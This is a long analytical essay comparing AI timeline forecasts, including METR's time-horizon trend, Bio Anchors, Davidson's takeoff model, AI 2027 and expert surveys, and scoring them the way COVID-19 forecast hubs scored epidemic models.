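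These were conditional projections, so a bad result could mean that the model was wrong or that its scenario hadn't happened. Howerton and colleagues therefore mainly scored the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions were still close to reality, which were 31% of the total. On average, a new variant not included in the scenarios became dominant after 22 weeks.

In the weeks included in the evaluation, the Scenario Hub's ensemble had 46% less error than a forecast of "no change" for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths. This is good evidence that models can add information several months ahead. The size of the gain is less certain, because the evaluators chose the relevant weeks and scenarios after seeing what had happened. In the worst round for cases, the ensemble had more than three times the error of the "no change" forecast.

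Overall, the ensemble did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, which used more recent data. It also often failed to predict changes of direction. Its central projection correctly classified deaths, cases and admissions as rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue. It predicted only 24% of the increases.

Combining models also reduced overconfidence. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the typical individual model. Someone who relied on the single long-range model that looked best would probably have been far too confident in its forecast.

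AI Futures Project now attaches a similar condition to its forecasts. Since the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, it has given dates on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would therefore at least partly excuse a missed date.

### The alternatives for AI in late 2026

Someone who rejects the AI 2027 timelines model can still get a forecast date from several other sources. Those dates differ by decades, partly because the forecasts aren't all about the same thing.

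The simplest option is to extend METR's trend. By May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it reaches Jurkovic's threshold of six working weeks in mid-2028 and Lifland's original threshold of ten working years in mid-2030. It reaches Kokotajlo's more recent threshold of one working year in mid-2029. These dates don't include any extra time a superhuman coder might need to become cheap and fast enough.

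The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would move any date on the trend line by about five months, which is small compared with the two years between Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's.

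But each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in METR's chart may have come from systems moving through this easier range.

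It's also unclear whether the trend applies to work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November and warned in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart implied. A model of coding progress could match METR's trend perfectly and still give too early a date for AI that replaces researchers.

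Another simple forecast gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure. If we count from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, the chance is 1 in 72. Holding it constant gives a median arrival date of about 2076. If we count from 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition, the chance is 1 in 16 and the median is about 2037.

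Neither starting year is obviously right, so this baseline is much less neutral than it looks. It also ignores everything AI systems have learned to do since the starting year, which makes it a poor forecast in 2026. It is still a useful check on claims that ignorance is a reason to favour a particular decade.

Expert panels are a third source of forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and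 the superforecasters' is 2047.

Those dates make agreement seem likely sooner than the full forecast implies, because they assume the panel will agree this century and leave out the 20% chance that it won't. For a single forecaster with the experts' median numbers, the overall chance of agreement reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, so a straight line between their dates puts the 62.5% point in the late 2050s.

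A panel's answer also depends on how people understand the question. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the same panel after critics found an error in how it had treated a question about what other panellists would think. One of those critics, titotal, was able to show the error without surveying any experts.

Forecasting platforms also provide alternative forecasts. Metaculus users have predicted when a weak form of general AI will arrive, defined as a single program that passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests. They have also predicted the arrival of a stronger form that must assemble a model car as well, and have usually put it several years later. Sarma and colleagues' doubts about using short-run records to judge AGI forecasts apply to both dates.

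AI Futures Project's replacements for the 2025 model are also alternatives to it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August they added a method that doesn't use time horizons and is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled their speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-times speed-up. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder around May 2028.

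This calculation has three inputs instead of the full model's dozens, but they come largely from staff surveys and judgment, and people may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

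Gregory Lewis suggests using a wide set of models, each with its own weight, which would also produce a date. If we give titotal's six curves equal weight and use Lifland's threshold, the median is around 2030, with a one-in-six chance that the threshold is never reached. Anyone using this method would have to defend their choice of weights.

They would also have to decide how to combine the curves. Suppose one model spreads its probability for AGI's arrival evenly over 2027 to 2031 and another spreads it over 2045 to 2055. The Forecast Hub's first ensemble averaged forecasts point by point, which here gives a range of 2036 to 2043. AGI has no chance of arriving in those years under either model, so planning around the average could lead someone to prepare for the wrong period. The Scenario Hub averaged probabilities, which here gives a 50% chance of each original period. Howerton and colleagues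 preferred this method when models represent different hypotheses about the world, as AI timelines models do.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, doubling every four months | 80% time horizon of one working year | Mid-2029 |
| Kokotajlo's simple speed-up method | Automated coder | About May 2028 |
| titotal's six curves, equally weighted | Superhuman coder | Median around 2030 |
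| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Constant chance, counted from 1956 | AGI | Median about 2076 |
| Constant chance, counted from 2012 | AGI | Median about 2037 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company could automate its programming in 2028 and still be far from a system that outperforms good professionals in every office job. But AI Futures Project expects automated programming to greatly speed up the remaining research, so it would be surprised by a twenty-year gap. Anyone who accepts both the 2028 date and the 2050 date has to believe that progress slows or spreads slowly after 2028.

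### Scoring AI forecasts like the Hub

In under two years, the Forecast Hub could score each model on as many as 17,006 combinations of place, week and how far ahead the model was forecasting. These outcomes weren't independent, but evaluators could still use them to rank the models within months. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be checked against only one date, so nobody can yet show that the AI 2027 model was better than extending METR's trend. The claim that it was the least bad model available was therefore a judgment about its assumptions.

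Forecasters could copy part of the Hub by regularly predicting things that someone will measure soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Extending METR's trend from the May measurement puts it in late 2026. METR can settle this disagreement long before anyone can settle the one about when AGI will arrive.

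Such a test is informative only if the baseline is demanding enough. Any model that predicts longer time horizons will easily beat "no change", but it may lose to "the trend continues". *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used three baselines of varying complexity, which makes it harder for modellers to look good by choosing a weak one. AI forecasters could similarly publish a simple extension of the trend beside each new model.

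Combining AI forecasts is also likely to help less than it did in the pandemic, because many of the forecasters rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of n forecasts typically misses by s years, and r measures how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If the forecasts are equally good and have no overall bias, their average typically misses by

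s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

If ten forecasts each typically miss by 10 years and their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by about 3 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by about 9 years, so the nine extra forecasts remove only about one year of error. COVID-19 models also had correlated errors. Most predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising, and so did the ensemble that combined them.

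Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, and many other forecasters use it too. In August, Kokotajlo noticed that his three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. He took this as some reason for more confidence, which is fair up to a point because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and each used the same model of how fast AI capabilities would grow. If that model is wrong, all three dates could be wrong in the same direction.

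In November several forecasters together brought forward their dates for a superhuman AI researcher. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

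They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the changes but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also wondered why forecasters had needed METR's report to believe what AI companies had already been saying about their own pace.

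Outsiders can't check most of what METR relied on. Infobae reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and that METR acknowledged this removed most of the evidence it had found most useful. METR also warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. If METR overestimated the speed-up, all the forecasters who relied on its report will have moved their dates too early, and averaging their forecasts won't correct the mistake.

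## How earlier AI forecasts and their critics have fared

The forecasters who moved their dates in November won't know for some time whether they were right. We can't score older forecasts of AGI either, because AGI hasn't arrived. But we can compare their inputs and shorter-range predictions with what happened, and do the same for their critics.

### Bio Anchors and one growth rate

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, finished the Biological Anchors report, or Bio Anchors. It estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" and when somebody could afford that much. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

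Cotra based the amount on six weighted comparisons with biology. Three, with a combined weight of 65%, were based on training a neural network roughly as capable as a brain, on tasks of different lengths. The others used the computation a brain performs while a person grows up (5%), the size of the human genome (10%), and the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history (10%). *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* said the combined estimate covered more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It called the report the most useful one so far but doubted that it should make anyone much less uncertain.

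Scott Alexander first reviewed the report in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, where he gives its results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

To get from an amount of computation to a date, Cotra projected effective compute, which combines physical computing power with improvements in algorithms. If the amount needed is G times what is available now, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

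years = log G / log g

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but that it grew 10.7 times. Physical compute alone grew 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0. Cotra had expected algorithms to contribute a factor of only about 1.3, which implies a forecast of about 2.8 for physical compute. Alexander puts the distance to AGI in 2020 at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which lets us estimate how much each error mattered.

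| Growth rate used | Growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts as forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she didn't assume that growth would stay constant for that long. But the table shows why Alexander blames algorithms for most of the error, since correcting that input alone removes nine of the ten years.

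The input came mainly from one paper by Hernandez and Brown on programs that classify images. They found that the best program of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, so the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving about every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but it made the estimate worse. Halving every 16 months is a factor of about 1.7 a year, which is still too low but closer to 3.0 than her 1.3 was.

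She was open about the weakness of her estimate for algorithmic progress, the model's least reliable input. Of the four main components, she had spent the least time on this one, and she expected many readers to want a different number. Readers who remembered only "2050" missed that caveat.

### Did the report carry information?

Alexander thinks Cotra was right to expect AI to improve mainly through more computation, and that she came fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. He thinks someone who had kept the structure of her forecast and corrected one or two inputs in 2020 would have had a forecast that looks far-sighted now.

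*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that a forecast should be judged by its answer, and also objects to how Cotra reached hers. People often make good rough estimates by multiplying several guesses, because guesses that are too high partly offset those that are too low. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by a factor of a little under five. This works only if every guess is in the right region, and the essay says it is doubtful that anyone could guess the computation needed for AGI that well.

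Errors in growth rates make the problem worse because they compound. Cotra's figure for algorithms was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, which becomes a factor of more than 20,000 after twelve years. A single guess in an ordinary rough estimate is unlikely to introduce such a large error.

The essay also objects to the evolutionary comparison, in which nematode worms do over 90% of the computing. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest comparisons cancel out, and that the date barely changes if only the most plausible one is kept. The essay imagines a government economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and generous aliens at the other. Even if the two cancel out, a minister reading it would have doubts about the rest of the forecast. Including an implausible comparison is a fair reason to trust the forecaster less, but it isn't why the forecast date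 was too late.

It is harder to tell what readers would have believed without the report. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that the report probably made effective altruists' policies worse, but offers little evidence that they would otherwise have expected AI sooner. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the model's dates were close to her overall view when she wrote the report. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040.

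It's also too early to say that 2050 was wrong. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey still gave 2050, for a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives this century, though Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts are earlier. But Cotra's estimate of how fast effective compute would grow was clearly wrong.

### Davidson's model, run again

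Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from Cotra's approach and added the effect of AI on AI research. In it, AI gradually takes over economic tasks as effective compute rises. His central estimate was that AI would need two orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another four to go from 20% to 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected the second stage to take about three years.

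In 2025 John Crox ran the model again with newer inputs, in *Takeoff speeds update*. Alexander presents the result as if better growth figures had moved the date to 2030 by themselves. Crox's own account is less tidy, because he made two changes:

| Inputs | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original values | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Less effective compute needed for full automation | 2032 |
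| Both changes | Late 2028 |

After allowing for a slowdown in growth and trying several scenarios, Crox settled on around 2030.

Using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, Crox put growth at about 12 times a year, compared with about 2.5 in the original model. These differ from the figures in Alexander's review, but the gap between the two rates leads to much the same conclusion. At 2.5 times a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, and at 12 times a year it takes 11.

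The other change rests on Crox's guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He considered anything from 1% to 10% possible and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. He then used it with Davidson's six orders of magnitude to work out how much more effective compute full automation would need, which lowered the requirement by a factor of 5,000. The more solid correction accounts for five or six years, and the rest depends on the 2.5% guess.

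A few of the rerun's forecasts can already be checked. In Crox's central scenario for the end of 2025, revenue at the leading AI companies grows 3 to 10 times in a year. It grew about 4.8 times at the three companies that Epoch AI counted. In his aggressive scenario, AI saturates nearly all the existing tests of reasoning by around then, including the first three levels of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best FrontierMath score that year was 40.7%. This is modest evidence against the aggressive scenario, in which AI automates everything by the end of 2026, but it is little help in judging whether the central scenario has the right date.

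### The critics of Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long dialogue with imaginary opponents. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

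Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs given that knowledge. We can plot the growth of computing power on a graph but not the other two, and not knowing either is enough to ruin the forecast. He also cited Platt's law, the observation that people always expect human-level AI in about thirty years, which a 2020 report with a median forecast of 2050 fitted exactly.

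He claimed that the method "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at all" and, separately, that his own view of how AI progresses implied Cotra's dates were too late. In the dialogue, his opponents object that he can't call an estimate both uninformative and biased in a known direction. He concedes that the objection has some merit and separates the claims in response. Only the second claim needed a rival model, and he never wrote his down in a form anyone could check. The closest he came to giving a date was an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious.

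The direction of Yudkowsky's second claim looks right so far. He also made a good technical criticism that Alexander's review passes over. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years, they became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone in 2021 should then have been able to match the best AI systems using pre-2006 methods and fifty times the computing power, which Yudkowsky thought was absurd. This was a kind of backtest, and it pointed to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which later proved to be the main error.

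He did worse when he was specific. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's design scaled up to the size of a human brain would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but partly by changing how they train and run their models, so nobody has tested exactly what he described. He also did better at predicting that somebody would find cheaper methods than at guessing which ones. He gave "mixture of experts", in which only part of a network works on each input, as an example of a technique that could make training cheaper, but he didn't expect much from it, and developers now use it widely.

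Yudkowsky's main prediction was that developers would find a different and cheaper route to AGI. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* says it has, because since 2024 developers have made models much better by letting them compute for longer before answering. A reader of that essay replies that this method gave about two years of progress almost for free, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Yudkowsky wrote that even a relatively small shift would make Cotra's calculation obsolete, which gives the essay some support but also makes his prediction easy to get right.

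Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He saw the biological anchors report as a tool for thinking about dates, not a complete forecast. He had already written on his blog, Cold Takes, that transformative AI could easily come much earlier or later for reasons the model left out, such as a breakthrough in algorithms or a lack of training data. Using the report this way is reasonable, but it makes the report harder to prove wrong.

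The blogger nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes in his review, made a narrower complaint. He said the report looked complicated, but its result depended on one or two numbers, mainly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. That assumption turned out not to be the problem. In an aside that turned out to be the best criticism anyone made of the report, he also questioned its forecast of algorithmic progress, because Cotra had spent little time on it and had relied on one paper about image classifiers.

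The critic didn't need a date of his own to make this criticism. But a reader who fully accepted it would have learned only that the 2050 date could be badly wrong, not whether it was too early or too late. Someone inclined to ignore AI could have taken the criticism as support for doing so.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn built an alternative forecast by keeping Cotra's structure and changing the inputs he disagreed with. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, rather than Cotra's 2 to 3.5, and gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors. His median for when developers could train transformative AI was 2036, or 2032 with more aggressive inputs. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress. Cotra allowed for twenty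 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the computation needed but treated the growth that would supply it as nearly known.

Hobbhahn was right about the direction but didn't go far enough. Growth of 3.0 times a year means a doubling about every seven and a half months, about twice as fast as he estimated for algorithms. His one change that made the date later, slower progress in chips, was a mistake, as he later said. He may then have overcorrected. In late 2023 he gave a substantial probability to AI that could automate most jobs before 2026, which didn't happen.

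Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist found the weak input without publishing a model, but Hobbhahn was the only critic who could show how much it moved the date. A foundation deciding in 2022 how to spend its money needed both findings. Hobbhahn's numbers were easy to correct when better data appeared, and he corrected them himself.

One reader of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* describes having to estimate in 2015 how large the market for carbon fibre in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so he didn't give a number. He explained why at the start of his report, then used the rest to describe ways the market could develop and how to respond to each. This gave his employers something they could use, which a bare "we don't know" wouldn't have done.

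### AI 2027 against 2025

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions it couldn't measure were on schedule.

The forecasters graded their own forecast, and they would have scored higher if they had counted each prediction equally, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category instead because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI capabilities.

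The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, and it was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

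The most important prediction for the rest of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the actual speedup was well behind the prediction. Most of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point. AI 2027 came out before METR released a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project says its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early that year. So AI 2027 misjudged the present more than the rate of change, which is worrying in a forecast that starts from the present.

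At 65% of the scenario's speed, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. By the time one of the graders answered questions at Second Thoughts, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and the valuation was roughly back on schedule.

The authors' median forecasts moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 at publication to late 2029, then back to mid-2028 by April 2026. Lifland's went from 2030 to 2033 before it began to move earlier. The comparison is rough because some of these dates are for a superhuman coder and others are for the slightly different automated coder.

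Kokotajlo's median forecast in April 2025 was 2028, and after a year of updates it ended up close to that. This could mean that his original judgment was good, or that it was lucky and the later corrections happened to cancel out. The large swings in between suggest that none of these medians should have been treated as accurate to within a year or two.

Kokotajlo also published a forecast in 2021 of AI through 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. Alexander, who wrote that post, helped write AI 2027 and isn't a neutral judge, but he lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive. Hobbhahn, who had no part in AI 2027, also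 thought Kokotajlo's intuitions about dates had been better than his own. This is good evidence that some people can forecast AI a few years ahead, though we noticed Kokotajlo partly because his forecast went well.

Few critics of AI 2027 made predictions that anyone could score. An exception is *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), whose author wanted a public prediction to point to at Christmas 2027. The essay predicts that by then nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. METR estimates that AI accounted for most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, which makes the second prediction look doubtful, but it has another year to run and "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

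### Four curves and one measurement

titotal's dispute with AI 2027 was partly about which curve to draw through METR's data, and newer data can now be compared with the curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The longest 80% time horizon METR had published by May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a system about 14 months newer. The table shows the time horizons, in hours, that simple versions of the curves give for the newer system's release date and two later dates. It leaves out the extra research speed-up that the AI 2027 model applied to every run.

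| Curve | 14 months (April 2026) | 22 months (December 2026) | 30 months (August 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 | 7.4 | 25 |
| Superexponential, starting at 4.5 months | 2.9 | 21 | 340 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.0 | 20 | 95 |

The increase from 15 minutes to 3.1 hours works out to one doubling every 3.9 months. METR's long-run trend, with a doubling every seven months, underestimated this increase by a factor of three. People who dismissed the faster growth of 2024 as a temporary bump were wrong, at least for the kind of task METR measures.

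The superexponential curve came closest, but this isn't much evidence for it. The steady curves on either side gave 2.2 and 4.0 hours, which are too close together to tell apart with one measurement of one system. A steady doubling every 3.9 months would fit perfectly, but only because we calculated that rate from the measurement. titotal's S-curve, which levels off at about ten hours, is also still possible, because the system has only reached three hours.

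The measurement is also rough. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the 15 minutes and the 3.1 hours come from slightly different tests. If METR's estimates of how long people take were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible, the 3.1 hours could be anything from 1.3 to 7.1. An error that affected every task equally would change the 15 minutes by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged, but nobody knows whether the error is equal for short and long tasks.

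How accurate AI 2027 appears can depend on which curve it is judged by. In early 2026, AI Futures Project found that the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had mistakenly drawn on the website. Readers who checked new systems against the published graph would have concluded that progress was a third slower than AI 2027 had forecast, when it almost exactly matched the simulation they thought they were looking at.

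That agreement needs some caution, because the authors picked the run for its arrival date, which was earlier than either forecaster's final median in April 2025. The same run reaches a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from 3.1 hours in the eight months after April, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. The run looked right early in the year, but it will soon look either remarkably good or clearly wrong, if anyone can measure a horizon that long.

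METR may not be able to measure the longer horizons in the table reliably. It considers measurements of 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about an hour, four times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about four hours, and most values in the table's later columns are higher than that.

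Better measurements in December would do little to distinguish the superexponential curve from the one with a steady 3.5-month doubling time. The two cross around then, at a time horizon of about 20 hours, and separate clearly only in 2027. The choice between them still matters, because going from 15 minutes to Lifland's original threshold of ten working years takes 37 months on the superexponential curve and 57 on the steady one.

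### Surveys that people have scored

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and was amazed. By his count, the experts' median forecast was too late for six milestones and too early for six. Others, such as the history essay, were reached in exactly the year forecast, and only one milestone fell outside the experts' 90% range.

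Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different experts, and their forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that soon. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

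Alexander suspects that many of the surveyed experts gave whatever number of years sounds right for a hard but possible problem, rather than making a forecast. Their typical date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about halfway between keeping the same date and always giving the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 experts did well partly because the usual number of years happened to be correct that time. Their answers about human-level AI were no more reliable. The median was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would do every task better than people, and 2138 when she asked when they would do every job.

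Regular forecasters have done better than this, at least over short periods. On Metaculus, the combined forecasts for 56 questions about AI beat Laplace's rule, though by a smaller margin than Metaculus forecasts did across all subjects.

A more recent survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected powerful AI soon. The survey's organisers recorded the latest value of each measure, so we can also compare the forecasts with an assumption of no change.

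| Question | Latest value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
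| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast beat "no change" on six of the seven questions. The exception was public concern about AI, which the respondents, who follow AI closely, expected to rise more than it did. Their 80% ranges contained the actual result about 77% of the time on average, which was much better than IHME's ranges did in March 2020. However, only about a third of the respondents gave usable ranges, and they were probably more careful than the rest.

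The forecasters did worst on revenue, which they underestimated even though they were unusually excited about AI. Part of the reason is that their starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that people who expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion from the right starting point.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move that expert's dates somewhat earlier, but not to assume that the most dramatic forecast is right. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several bold claims that failed, including one person's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and another's offer to bet up to $100,000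 on AGI by the end of that year.

The short-range forecasting scores in Epoch AI's review don't show whom to believe about AGI. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a forecaster who expects AGI to take decades, disagree largely about what the scores mean, so both could have predicted the 2025 scores perfectly. Lifland thinks that high scores on coding and research tasks bring the automation of AI research close, and Erdil thinks they leave most of the work still to do.
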